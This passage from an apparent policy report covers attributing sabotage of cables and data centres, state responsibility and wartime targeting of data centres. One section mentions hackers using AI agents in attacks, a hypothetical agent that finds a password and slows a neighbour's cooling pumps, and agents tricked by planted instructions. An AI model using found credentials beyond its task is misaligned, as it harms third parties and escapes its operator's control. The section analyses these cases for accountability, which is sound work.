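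A company's local office may also be unable to carry out an order. For example, an Australian minister could order a cloud company's Sydney office to suspend an account that only engineers in Seattle can reach. The act excuses a company that took all reasonable steps to comply, so the company might avoid punishment while the account stayed open. A government that intends to rely on such an order should rehearse it with the operator on a test account.

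## Finding the cause and naming the attacker

Governments can use most emergency powers without knowing who caused an incident. But they need to identify the attacker to arrest someone, impose sanctions or strike back, and much of the evidence belongs to private companies.

### From a slowed pump to a foreign government

Attribution is a chain of steps, from preserving the evidence to deciding whether to publish the result. The table shows each step for the slowed cooling pumps in the Ohio example.

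| Step | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Memory of the pump controllers, door records, camera footage | Data centre developer |
| Establish the cause | Pump settings, temperature readings, times when chips shut down | Developer, cloud company, pump manufacturer |
| Link it to people | Remote login records, details of the account or server the intruder used | Maintenance contractor, other cloud providers, payment companies |
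| Link them to a sponsor | Intercepted messages, payments, informants | Mostly intelligence agencies |
| State a confidence level | All of the above, and what is missing | Police and intelligence analysts |
| Decide whether to publish | The assessment, and the likely cost of revealing it | Ministers, or a company's managers |

Preserving evidence is the most urgent step because wiping the controllers to restart the pumps could destroy it. Tenants hold evidence too. If the intruder also got into the computers, a model developer's logs may be the only way to tell whether anyone copied its weights.

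An attribution becomes less certain with each finding it depends on. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that someone slowed the pumps deliberately. If someone did, they are 80 percent sure which group it was, and if they have the right group, they are 70 percent sure that a state directed it. Each finding looks fairly solid alone, but the chance that the whole account is correct is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53 percent.

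American intelligence analysts use standard terms for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. The analysts separately rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of the evidence. An estimate of 70 percent based on one informant is easier to overturn than the same estimate based on a dozen independent records.

Investigators can also know who caused damage without knowing whether it was intended. In 2024 a Houthi missile disabled a ship in the Red Sea, and the ship's dragging anchor damaged cables. Opderbeck thinks it unlikely that the Houthis fired the missile to damage the cables.

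### Why location at sea matters so much

In submarine cable cases, attribution can fail because a ship can carry much of the evidence away. Investigators' options depend largely on where the ship is.

A country's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and its police can generally act there against a foreign ship that damages a cable. The country also controls fishing and seabed resources in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends from the territorial sea out to 200 nautical miles from the coast. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) leaves authority over foreign ships there mostly to their flag state, the country that registered them. Flag states must make it a crime to damage a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence, but the country that lost the cable has little power to make them prosecute.

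In February 2025 the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-registered ship with a Chinese crew, anchored about six nautical miles off southwestern Taiwan, within easy reach of the police. Charts marked the area as a no-anchoring zone. The ship did not answer seven calls from the coast guard, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan orders jailed Chinese captain to pay 560 000 for damages*. When a cable to the Penghu islands failed, the coast guard took the ship to port.

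In June a Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison for damaging the cable intentionally. The captain admitted ordering the crew to drop anchor but claimed it was only negligence, according to gCaptain's *China's Maritime Gambit Is Backfiring*. Taiwan deported the other seven crew members without charge for lack of evidence, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Prosecutors had the ship and everyone on board in custody but could build a case only against the captain. For the conviction, they did not have to prove that anyone in China had ordered the damage.

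Sweden had much less evidence in November 2024, when two cables broke in its exclusive economic zone and suspicion fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese ship. China at first refused to let Swedish investigators inspect the ship. By the time China agreed, the voyage recorder had overwritten the relevant data, and the investigators never got the onboard camera footage, according to *Testing the waters* (Yeh, 2025), a report for the China Strategic Risks Institute, a think tank. Sweden concluded that it did not have enough evidence to judge whether the damage was deliberate.

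On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone. Finnish authorities urged it to enter territorial waters and boarded it there. Although Finland had both the ship and the crew, the Helsinki District Court ruled in October 2025 that it lacked jurisdiction to try the captain and two officers.

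*Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the district court based its decision on article 97 of UNCLOS. Under that article, only the flag state or a crew member's home country may prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. The court treated the dragging anchor as such an incident, which left the case to the Cook Islands, Georgia and India.

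The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed this decision in August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident. But when Finnish authorities contacted the ship after the first cable broke, the crew falsely told them that both anchors were secure. The ship sailed on for more than three hours and broke four more cables. According to a case note in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime law decisions, the court held that this conduct no longer counted as an incident of navigation. Finland could hear the case because the consequences occurred there, although the Cook Islands also had jurisdiction.

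*Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the three officers had already left Finland, so the reversal may have come too late. An application for leave to appeal was also heading to the Supreme Court in late October, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026).

In November 2026 the district court convicted the captain and a crew member of another ship, the Fitburg, of aggravated sabotage and sentenced them to three and a half years and just under three years. The ship had dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor along the seabed for about 130 kilometres, damaging two telecoms cables. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

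In the Fitburg case, the court found that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg and that its locking mechanism worked, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). This physical evidence makes an accidental drop harder to believe. Perälä (2026) reports in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* that the court accepted jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and had effects in Finland.

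The two Finnish decisions make jurisdiction depend partly on the crew's state of mind. A captain who was only careless may still answer only to the flag state. Investigators therefore need some evidence of intent before they can be confident of getting a trial, and a saboteur who fakes an accident convincingly might avoid the court.

Leaving a case to the flag state can result in little punishment. In October 2023 the Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, damaged a gas pipeline and telecoms cables between Finland and Estonia. Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage but dropped the charge in November 2026, reportedly because they could not find key witnesses. The captain was fined about $500 for two minor offences, although the damage reportedly exceeded $50 million (Mok, 2026, *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*).

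A data centre is easier to investigate in one respect, because it stays in one place and local police can get a warrant to search it. Investigators are more likely to lose the trail when they follow an intruder through servers in other countries. In 2013 a review for President Obama found that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Since October 2022 an agreement under the CLOUD Act has let British and American investigators send some requests directly to providers in the other country, but no such agreement covers Russia or China.

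### Twelve suspected cases

Yeh looked for a pattern in 12 incidents between January 2021 and April 2025 in which government agencies had investigated possible sabotage and ruled out natural causes. Yeh compiled the cases from media reports and recorded where the damage occurred and who owned and registered the ship. Investigators had identified a suspect vessel in ten cases, and eight of those vessels had links to China or Russia through their flag or owner.

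Several of the ships also behaved strangely, dragging anchors for long distances, zigzagging near cables or switching off their tracking signals. Yeh concludes that China and Russia may be using cable sabotage as a grey-zone tactic, meaning hostile action kept deniable or below the level that would provoke a military response. Yeh accepts that intent is extremely difficult to prove in any single case.

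The eight-out-of-ten figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If officials are quicker to suspect Chinese and Russian ships, more of those ships will appear on a list of official suspects. Yeh does not compare the figure with the two countries' share of ordinary traffic in the same waters, which is probably high near Taiwan and Russia's Baltic ports. The 12 cases are also less than 2 percent of the 650 to 870 cable faults normally expected worldwide over that period.

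A ship's flag and owner are poor clues to who gave it orders. The list counts the Vezhen as a Chinese link because a Chinese leasing company owned it, although Swedish prosecutors had ruled out sabotage in February 2025. It does not count the Eagle S, which had Russian oil links, because the ship was registered in the Cook Islands and had an owner in the United Arab Emirates. The 12 cases also include the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines, in which the suspect was Ukrainian.

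The study is more useful on jurisdiction. Eight of the 12 incidents took place entirely in exclusive economic zones, where the country that suffered the damage has the least power to investigate.

Later evidence on intent is mixed. In August 2026, officials from several European countries told Martin's outlet, The Record, that their governments were increasingly confident the Baltic incidents were accidental and not directed by the Kremlin. The Fitburg verdict three months later gives reason to doubt that at least one of the incidents was accidental, but it is much weaker evidence that the Kremlin was involved, because a crew can commit sabotage without a government's orders.

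### Five outages in one week

Failures close together can also look like an attack when there wasn't one. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyber attack or any link between the outages, according to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

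Clusters like this occur by chance more often than people might expect. If major outages happen independently, at an average of one a week, the chance of five or more in a particular week is about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 percent. The true rate is uncertain, and a higher one would make such weeks much more common.

Failures can also share a cause that involves no attacker. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on patching flaws that AI had found, which many organisations were rushing to do. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, a large earthquake off Taiwan in late 2025 disrupted six international cables in rapid succession, and an analyst who knew only the timing might have suspected China.

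If three AI data centres failed in the same week, investigators would need to find the cause of each failure before naming a common attacker. A cooling contractor shared by all three would be a better lead than the timing, but the cause might still be a faulty update from the contractor rather than an attack.

### Naming hackers in public

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced they had shut down two systems, QScan and QTRouter, that Chinese hackers allegedly used against American infrastructure and government networks. The systems infected devices around the world and routed the hackers' traffic through them, making attacks seem to come from outside China, according to FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026).

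American officials publicly tied the tools to a group called QTFY, and the group to a company, named in the Columbia Gorge News report as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. They also said that QTFY sold hacking services to customers in the Chinese government. This is evidence of a commercial relationship with the state, but the government may not have ordered every attack, and whether it is legally responsible for them is a separate question.

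CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* reports that an FBI agent's affidavit dates the hacking from 2018 to 2026. The agent lists three national laboratories among the "victims", which indicates successful break-ins, but describes NASA and the Senate only as "targeted". The distinction is useful because public warnings often don't separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. Officials will probably keep their assessments of the damage secret.

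The affidavit supported a request to seize internet domains, so the government had to put some evidence before a court. But that evidence faced a much easier test than it would at a trial, where a defence lawyer could challenge it. The government also went public weeks before President Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington, even though the visit gave it a diplomatic reason to wait.

The FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published a warning about the group on the same day (*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Even if nobody is arrested, naming a group this way can help other companies search their own systems for signs of the same tools.

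Governments also name attackers jointly. In April 2026 agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and other countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were spying and stealing data through networks of hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). CISA and foreign partners had also issued a joint warning about Chinese hackers in August 2025.

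A joint statement is harder for China to dismiss as American rivalry, and it gives a German or Japanese data centre a warning from its own government. But it may not be much stronger as evidence, because nine of ten signatories may have relied on the tenth's investigation instead of doing their own.

### Does naming deter attackers?

Many proposals assume that exposure discourages attacks. Germond argues in *Critical Undersea Infrastructures* that deterring cable sabotage requires quick and credible attribution, and wants governments to denounce the culprits publicly. The article offers no evidence that denunciation has worked.

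Public exposure does not seem to have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The United States and its allies exposed the group's campaign in May 2023, and by January 2024 American officials had removed its software from hundreds of routers, according to AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024). Yet the joint warning of April 2026 listed Volt Typhoon among the groups using hijacked devices. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the group seeks access that China could use to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. An armed force might value such access enough to accept some embarrassment from being exposed.

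The best evidence that publicly naming attackers deters them comes from 2014 and 2015. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies and later threatened sanctions. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply since mid-2014. But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces at the time, and the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the publicity.

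Publicly naming attackers may deter more attacks than the record shows, because nobody can count the attacks that a government called off for fear of exposure. Still, the record gives little reason to expect that naming alone will protect a data centre. Naming probably works better when it leads to consequences the attacker cares about, such as lost trade or the arrest of a hacker who travels abroad.

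### An independent body to name attackers

Some researchers want an international organisation to investigate major attacks, partly because few people outside an alliance will trust its members' accusations. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics with no government members. The consortium would examine evidence from victims and publish its findings and methods.

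The usual objection is that states will not share their intelligence or give up the choice of when to name an attacker. An intercepted message may be the best proof that a government ordered an attack, but publishing it could reveal how the spies got it. A government may also stay silent so it can keep watching the hackers or avoid public pressure to retaliate. The British attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

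Chemical weapons inspections offer a partial precedent for naming attackers. In 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let its inspectorate identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. The investigators could use samples, munition fragments and witnesses, but the evidence linking a hacking company to a ministry may exist only in secret files.

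An independent body would also need access. Like Sweden, it would have needed China's consent to board the Yi Peng 3. Access is more likely at data centres, because a government could require operators and their main contractors to preserve records and admit investigators after a serious incident.

The United States briefly had a similar body for establishing causes, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up in 2022. In 2024 it published a detailed account of how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud, which it blamed on a series of avoidable mistakes by the company. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

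The most practical arrangement would probably split the work between a standing board and governments. The board, with legal access to records, could establish the cause and publish it, much as air accident investigators do. Governments would still decide whether to name a foreign sponsor. Anyone who wants an independent verdict on China or Russia would not get one, but other operators would learn what to fix without intelligence agencies having to reveal their sources.

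### Attacks from rented computers

Cloud computing makes it harder to link an attack to the people behind it. Someone can rent a server in Virginia for an hour, use it to attack a hospital and close the account. The hospital's records would point to the cloud company, which probably did not know what the customer was doing.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they connect from, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run similar checks. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The Biden administration left office a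 year later without finalizing the rule.

Customer identification would give investigators a place to start, but criminals can use stolen identities or rent from a provider in a country without such rules. They can also avoid renting by using other people's infected devices, such as routers, whose owners would pass any identity check. QTFY's systems did this, and the FBI found that another network, Raptor Train, had infected more than 200,000 devices.

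Identifying customers is more promising when they rent large amounts of AI computing. Someone who needs 10,000 chips for two months has to negotiate a contract and pay millions of dollars, which leaves more evidence than renting a server for an hour. A rule limited to large customers would also burden far fewer people. It would do little to catch an attacker who needs only a few chips, so it would be better suited to finding out who is training a dangerous model.

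Identity records are of limited use without logs of what each account did. In 2023 the State Department used detailed logs to discover that its email had been stolen from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft sold those logs as a premium feature at the time, so customers with cheaper plans lacked them. It later gave more of these customers access and extended its standard log retention period from 90 to 180 days.

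Even 180 days can be too short, because if an intruder entered 200 days before anyone noticed, the record of the first break-in would already be gone. A 2021 order requires American federal agencies to keep many logs for 30 months, but that would cover less than a third of the QTFY campaign. Keeping everything for eight years would be expensive and would create a detailed record of customers' activities that thieves could steal. A reasonable compromise would be to keep login and payment records for several years and delete more sensitive details much sooner.

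### When an AI agent causes the harm

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models as AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to attack about 30 organisations. It said the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published little of the evidence for that link.

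People chose the targets in that case and are responsible for using the AI tool, so its use does not make blame especially hard to assign. But it does change who holds the evidence. The model developer may have the hackers' instructions and a record of the agent's steps, while the cloud provider may see only that an account was busy. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own chips, no developer would have had those records.

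Blame is harder to assign when nobody ordered an attack. Suppose a cloud company tells an AI agent to reduce a data centre's electricity bill, and the agent finds a password and uses it to slow the pumps in a neighbouring building. Computer crime laws generally require intent or knowledge, so prosecutors might have no one to charge. The neighbour could still sue the cloud company for giving the agent too much access or failing to supervise it, and the company might blame the model developer.

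A company is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI agent acted independently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small civil claim, so it is only a modest guide to how courts would handle a case about damage to a data centre.

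An outsider might also have tricked the agent, for example by planting instructions in a document that it read. To distinguish this from a bad order or an unprompted mistake, investigators would need the agent's instructions, the material it read, the model version and a list of its actions and permissions. The company that deployed the agent is usually best placed to keep these records, but it may also have the most to lose from them. A rule on agents that can control critical equipment should therefore require a copy that the company cannot alter after an accident.

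## When a state is legally answerable, and when a data centre may be attacked

Even when investigators know who slowed a pump or launched a drone, international law determines whether a government must answer for it. The rules differ between peacetime and war.

### When an act belongs to a state

The usual starting point is the set of articles on state responsibility in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. International courts treat most of the articles as customary law, meaning practice that states follow because they accept it as binding, although the articles are not a treaty and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them.

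Suppose investigators know who slowed the cooling pumps in the Ohio example. A foreign state could be responsible in any of four situations:

- The intruder was an officer of its armed forces or intelligence services. A state answers for its own organs even when an officer on duty disobeys orders.
- The intruder worked for a private body that the state's law empowers to use public authority, such as a company licensed to carry out surveillance for the police.
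- The intruder belonged to a group that the state instructed, directed or controlled.
- The intruder acted independently, but the government later adopted the attack as its own.

A state does not adopt an act merely by praising it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this made the occupation an act of the state. A minister who only said that the Ohio site deserved its outage would have done much less than Iran's leaders did.

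Most disputes about hackers concern groups outside government. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attribute to a state the conduct of people acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state, but do not say how much control is enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "effective control" of the particular operation. The United States had paid, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and helped choose some of their targets, but the court did not hold it responsible for everything the rebels did.

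In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test for organised armed groups, called "overall control". Under this test, a state could be responsible if it supported a group and helped plan its general activity, even if it did not order each operation. The ICJ rejected the test for state responsibility in 2007. The choice of test matters for a data centre because investigators may find monthly payments from a ministry to a hacking group but no message about the pumps. The payments and a shared plan might satisfy the looser test, but the ICJ would require evidence that the state directed or controlled the Ohio attack itself. Even the tribunal required specific instructions when the attackers were individuals or a loose crowd, and many hackers are closer to that than to an army.

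QTFY, the Chinese group that American officials named in August, illustrates the difficulty. If a ministry paid it to break into a named laboratory, the break-in was probably China's act. If QTFY broke in on its own initiative and then sold the files to the ministry, the sale alone would not prove instruction or control.

A state may also break the law by doing nothing. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, and said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this rule applies to hacking. If it applies, a country that received proof that servers on its territory were attacking the Ohio site would have to take reasonable steps to stop them, whoever had rented them.

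### What the victim may do in reply

The table shows the main lawful replies to an attack in peacetime.

| Reply | Example | When it is available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act | Expelling diplomats | At any time | Must not break a treaty or other legal duty |
| Countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful | Disabling the attacking state's hacking servers | After that state breaks international law | No force; must aim to end the wrong or obtain reparation |
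| Plea of necessity | Disabling a server in a country that did nothing wrong | When an essential interest faces grave and imminent danger and nothing else would work | Must not seriously harm another state's essential interests |
| Self-defence | Military force | After an armed attack, and in many states' view just before one | Must be necessary and proportionate |

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must normally ask the other state to stop, give notice of what it plans and offer to negotiate, although it can act at once if waiting would leave it unprotected. Its countermeasures must be proportionate, should be reversible where possible, and must end when the other state complies. They cannot violate fundamental human rights, so the United States could not answer the Ohio attack by disabling a hospital. Governments disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures on a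 victim's behalf. In 2019, Estonia said they may and France said they may not.

The notice requirement suits a trade dispute better than a cyber attack, because a warning gives the hackers time to move. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert intrusion does not always have to give notice. But a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it acted on the account of the pump attack that was only 53 percent likely to be right, there would be almost an even chance that it had wronged an innocent government.

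Slowing the pumps for three days probably would not justify military force. The ICJ reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and most governments that have commented on hacking assess it by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Chips shutting down and restarting looks more like an outage than a bombing. If the heat had started a fire that killed workers, the argument for self-defence would be much stronger.

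### The UN's voluntary norms

Since 2015, UN groups have produced non-binding norms on states' conduct in cyberspace. The main one on this subject, as summarised in *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), is that states should not conduct or knowingly allow cyber operations that damage infrastructure serving the public. Under related norms, states should protect their own critical infrastructure and respond to requests for help when another country's is attacked.

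Because designation varies by country, the norms cover Britain's data centres more clearly than those of a country that has never designated any. The norms also deal only with cyber operations, so they do not cover a drone strike, although the UN Charter already bans one in peacetime.

If a state breaks only a norm, the victim state can protest, expel diplomats or cut off aid, as it could have done anyway. It cannot take countermeasures or claim reparation unless the act also broke a legal rule. The norm on infrastructure offers less protection than it seems to, because it condemns only operations that already violate a state's obligations. Its value is mostly political, in that governments that would never sign a treaty have accepted it. Repeated practice can also eventually turn a norm into customary law.

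### The two-part test

The law of war permits attacks only on military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for whether an object qualifies. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law. The test applies equally to the state that started the war and the state defending itself.

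For a data centre, the important words are usually "use" (what it does now) and "purpose" (what the enemy intends it to do). A site that processes drone footage for an army contributes to military action, but Just Security points out that a site holding only park rangers' personnel files does not, even if the army employs the rangers.

Reports differ on how Iran explained its March strikes on AWS. According to Just Security's March analysis, state television announced that the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting enemy forces. Read literally, that is an admission of illegality, because an attacker must establish what a building does before bombing it. The Intercept reports that the aim was to highlight that role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew what the role was. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also claimed that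 the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If Iran had good evidence of this, the sites probably met the first part of the test.

Nobody has published such evidence. The American military buys cloud computing from Amazon, but its localisation rule normally keeps defence data out of sites like these. Armed forces do have a reason to run AI near the fighting, because distance delays the answers. Military use of the Gulf sites was therefore possible, though it would more likely have involved running AI systems than storing secret files.

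The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if its status is in doubt. Commanders can't eliminate uncertainty in war, so they have to weigh how good their information is, what they would gain from an attack, and how many civilians would suffer if they were wrong. Moffet and Travers conclude in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. Just Security's analysis reaches no conclusion because too little information is public. On the available evidence, the strikes seem more likely unlawful than not, but convicting a commander would require proof of what that person knew, and Iran's intelligence files are secret.

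On 31 March, after the Tasnim list, Iranian state media again threatened American technology companies by name, according to Georgia Tech. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an attacker must assess each object separately and cannot treat a whole sector or network as a target. Naming a company therefore does not establish that any particular building is a lawful target.

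### Contracts, computing power and money

Lawyers disagree about whether a military contract can make a data centre a target before the armed forces use it. In Just Security's March analysis, the contract itself carries no weight, and the test is whether the particular site serves the military or certainly will. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two law professors at the US military academy at West Point, says a contract for military use of the equipment may be enough evidence of what the enemy intends. It adds that servers may qualify as targets because of their capabilities, such as exceptional processing power.

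A contract that reserves halls at a named site is good evidence that the military will use that site, but one that lets the Pentagon use any part of Amazon's network is very weak evidence that it will use the company's data centres in Bahrain. Treating a data centre as a target because of its processing power is riskier, since this could make Abilene and every other large AI campus targets before any military use. Just Security's July article sets a stricter standard, under which a reasonable commander needs reliable evidence that the military will use the object, and suitability for conversion is not enough.

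Past use does not make a data centre a lawful target either. The Intercept cites an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose chips helped build Anthropic's Claude, which the American military reportedly used in its air campaign against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the site could become targetable if it were currently refining a model in use in military operations, for example to improve how the model classifies objects. Having trained the model a year earlier would not be enough. An enemy would struggle to tell from outside whether the site was still refining the model.

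The United States also claims a right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort financially, such as oil for export. Most states reject this because almost any profitable business pays taxes. The American view would also let Iran call any large Amazon site a target because of its revenue, without showing that the military used it. The same issue may arise from the strike of 11 March, when a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, a state-run bank. Holding deposits that helped finance the war would count as a contribution to military action only on the American view, whereas running an army's supply system from the building would count on either view.

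### Russia, Ukraine and striking back

Russia gave a more specific reason for its strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reported Russia's claim that sites run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar supplied fast internet to Ukraine's armed forces. Supporting military communications can satisfy the first part of the test. In October, Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026) reported four more targets, which Russia said it had hit to disrupt logistics and the control of troops. That is a military aim, but it does not show what each of the four sites did, and the law requires each site to be assessed separately.

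President Zelensky presented the first strike on Yandex as retaliation. "We hit back," he told journalists, adding that he could not give all the details, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation cannot legally justify hitting a civilian data centre. The strike was lawful only if the Yandex site was itself a military objective.

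States outside the protocol have slightly more freedom to carry out reprisals. The United States disputes that customary law bans all reprisals against civilian objects, but even on that view a state must first demand that the enemy stop, give a warning and try other means. It can also retaliate only against the state that broke the law. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Iran had hit the site with cruise missiles in response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin. If that was the reason, it does not justify the strike, because Bahrain did not attack Darkhovin and a building in Bahrain does not become American territory because Amazon is an American company.

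### Military and civilian tenants in one building

Suppose a data centre has ten halls under one roof. An army runs its targeting software in one, while hospitals, banks and shops use the other nine. If the army's hall makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss would offer a definite military advantage, most lawyers regard the whole building as a military objective, even though civilians use 90 percent of it. If the halls were separate buildings, only the army's would qualify.

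Even when a data centre qualifies as a target, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. If an attacker cannot hit only part of a building, the United States and Israel regard the whole building as one military object, so damage to civilian servers in the other nine halls would not count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must still weigh damage to the civilian parts.

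| Expected harm | Whole-building view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among staff or neighbours | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to other civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses its software | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Civilian servers in the nine halls | Does not count | Counts |
| Erased civilian data | Generally does not count | Disputed |
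| Failed payments, with no physical harm | Unsettled; inconvenience does not count | Unsettled; inconvenience does not count |

The two views differ less about a hospital's patients than about its servers, because both require the attacker to consider foreseeable deaths. But the attacker may not know that a hospital uses the building, since cloud companies rarely reveal what runs in each data centre. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could cause. An attacker who has received this information cannot plausibly call the deaths unforeseeable, though the company would have to keep it accurate as tenants moved.

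Moffet and Travers go further than either view, arguing that bombing a mixed site may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot single out the military servers, as a cyber attack sometimes can. On the ICRC view, an attacker who could disable the army's hall by hacking would have to consider doing so. Hacking might save the hospital's service, but it requires access to the right system, and a duty to consider it could encourage attacks that are harder to trace.

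Cloud engineers are normally civilians, so attackers may not target them except while they directly participate in hostilities. The ICRC's test for direct participation requires an act likely to cause military harm, a direct causal link and an intention to help one side at the other's expense. Replacing a failed pump would be very unlikely to meet this test, but adjusting a model to find targets for a raid that night might. Engineers who keep their legal protection can still die in a lawful strike on the building, so their employer has reason to keep military work away from crowded offices.

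### Redundancy in the proportionality calculation

Redundancy affects whether a strike is legal as well as how much damage it does. Suppose an army keeps identical intelligence files at four sites. Destroying one leaves three copies, so the attacker gains little and can justify little civilian harm. If the army instead runs AI systems at four sites of equal size, all at full capacity, destroying one removes a quarter of its computing power. Spare copies therefore reduce the value of striking stored data more than that of striking AI services.

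Experts disagree about where redundancy belongs in the legal test for an attack. Just Security's March analysis says a strike on one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, but a small one that counts for less in the proportionality calculation. The Lieber Institute article suggests that enough copies might remove the advantage, so the server would not be a military objective. By contrast, *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says the assessment of advantage must ignore redundancy.

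UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which refers to the circumstances at the time, because a spare copy is one of those circumstances. But an attacker often doesn't know how many copies exist, and if a spare copy ruled out an attack, an army could make its servers immune just by copying files. Just Security's approach deals with both problems fairly well, since it lets the attacker strike a useful target but reduces the civilian harm that the strike can justify.

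Good backups make a civilian user such as a hospital safer if its data centre is struck, but they also make the strike less likely to be disproportionate. When a Russian strike damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv on 25 September, the company said all its services continued from other sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). A strike on a Cosmonova site the next day interrupted several television channels. If an army had shared both buildings equally, the first strike would have been easier to justify, because fewer civilians lost services.

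Planners can also consider the military advantage of destroying several sites together. Britain and several other states said when they joined the protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack considered as a whole. An attacker who planned to destroy all four sites in one night could therefore count the loss of every copy as part of that advantage.

### Should military work have its own sites?

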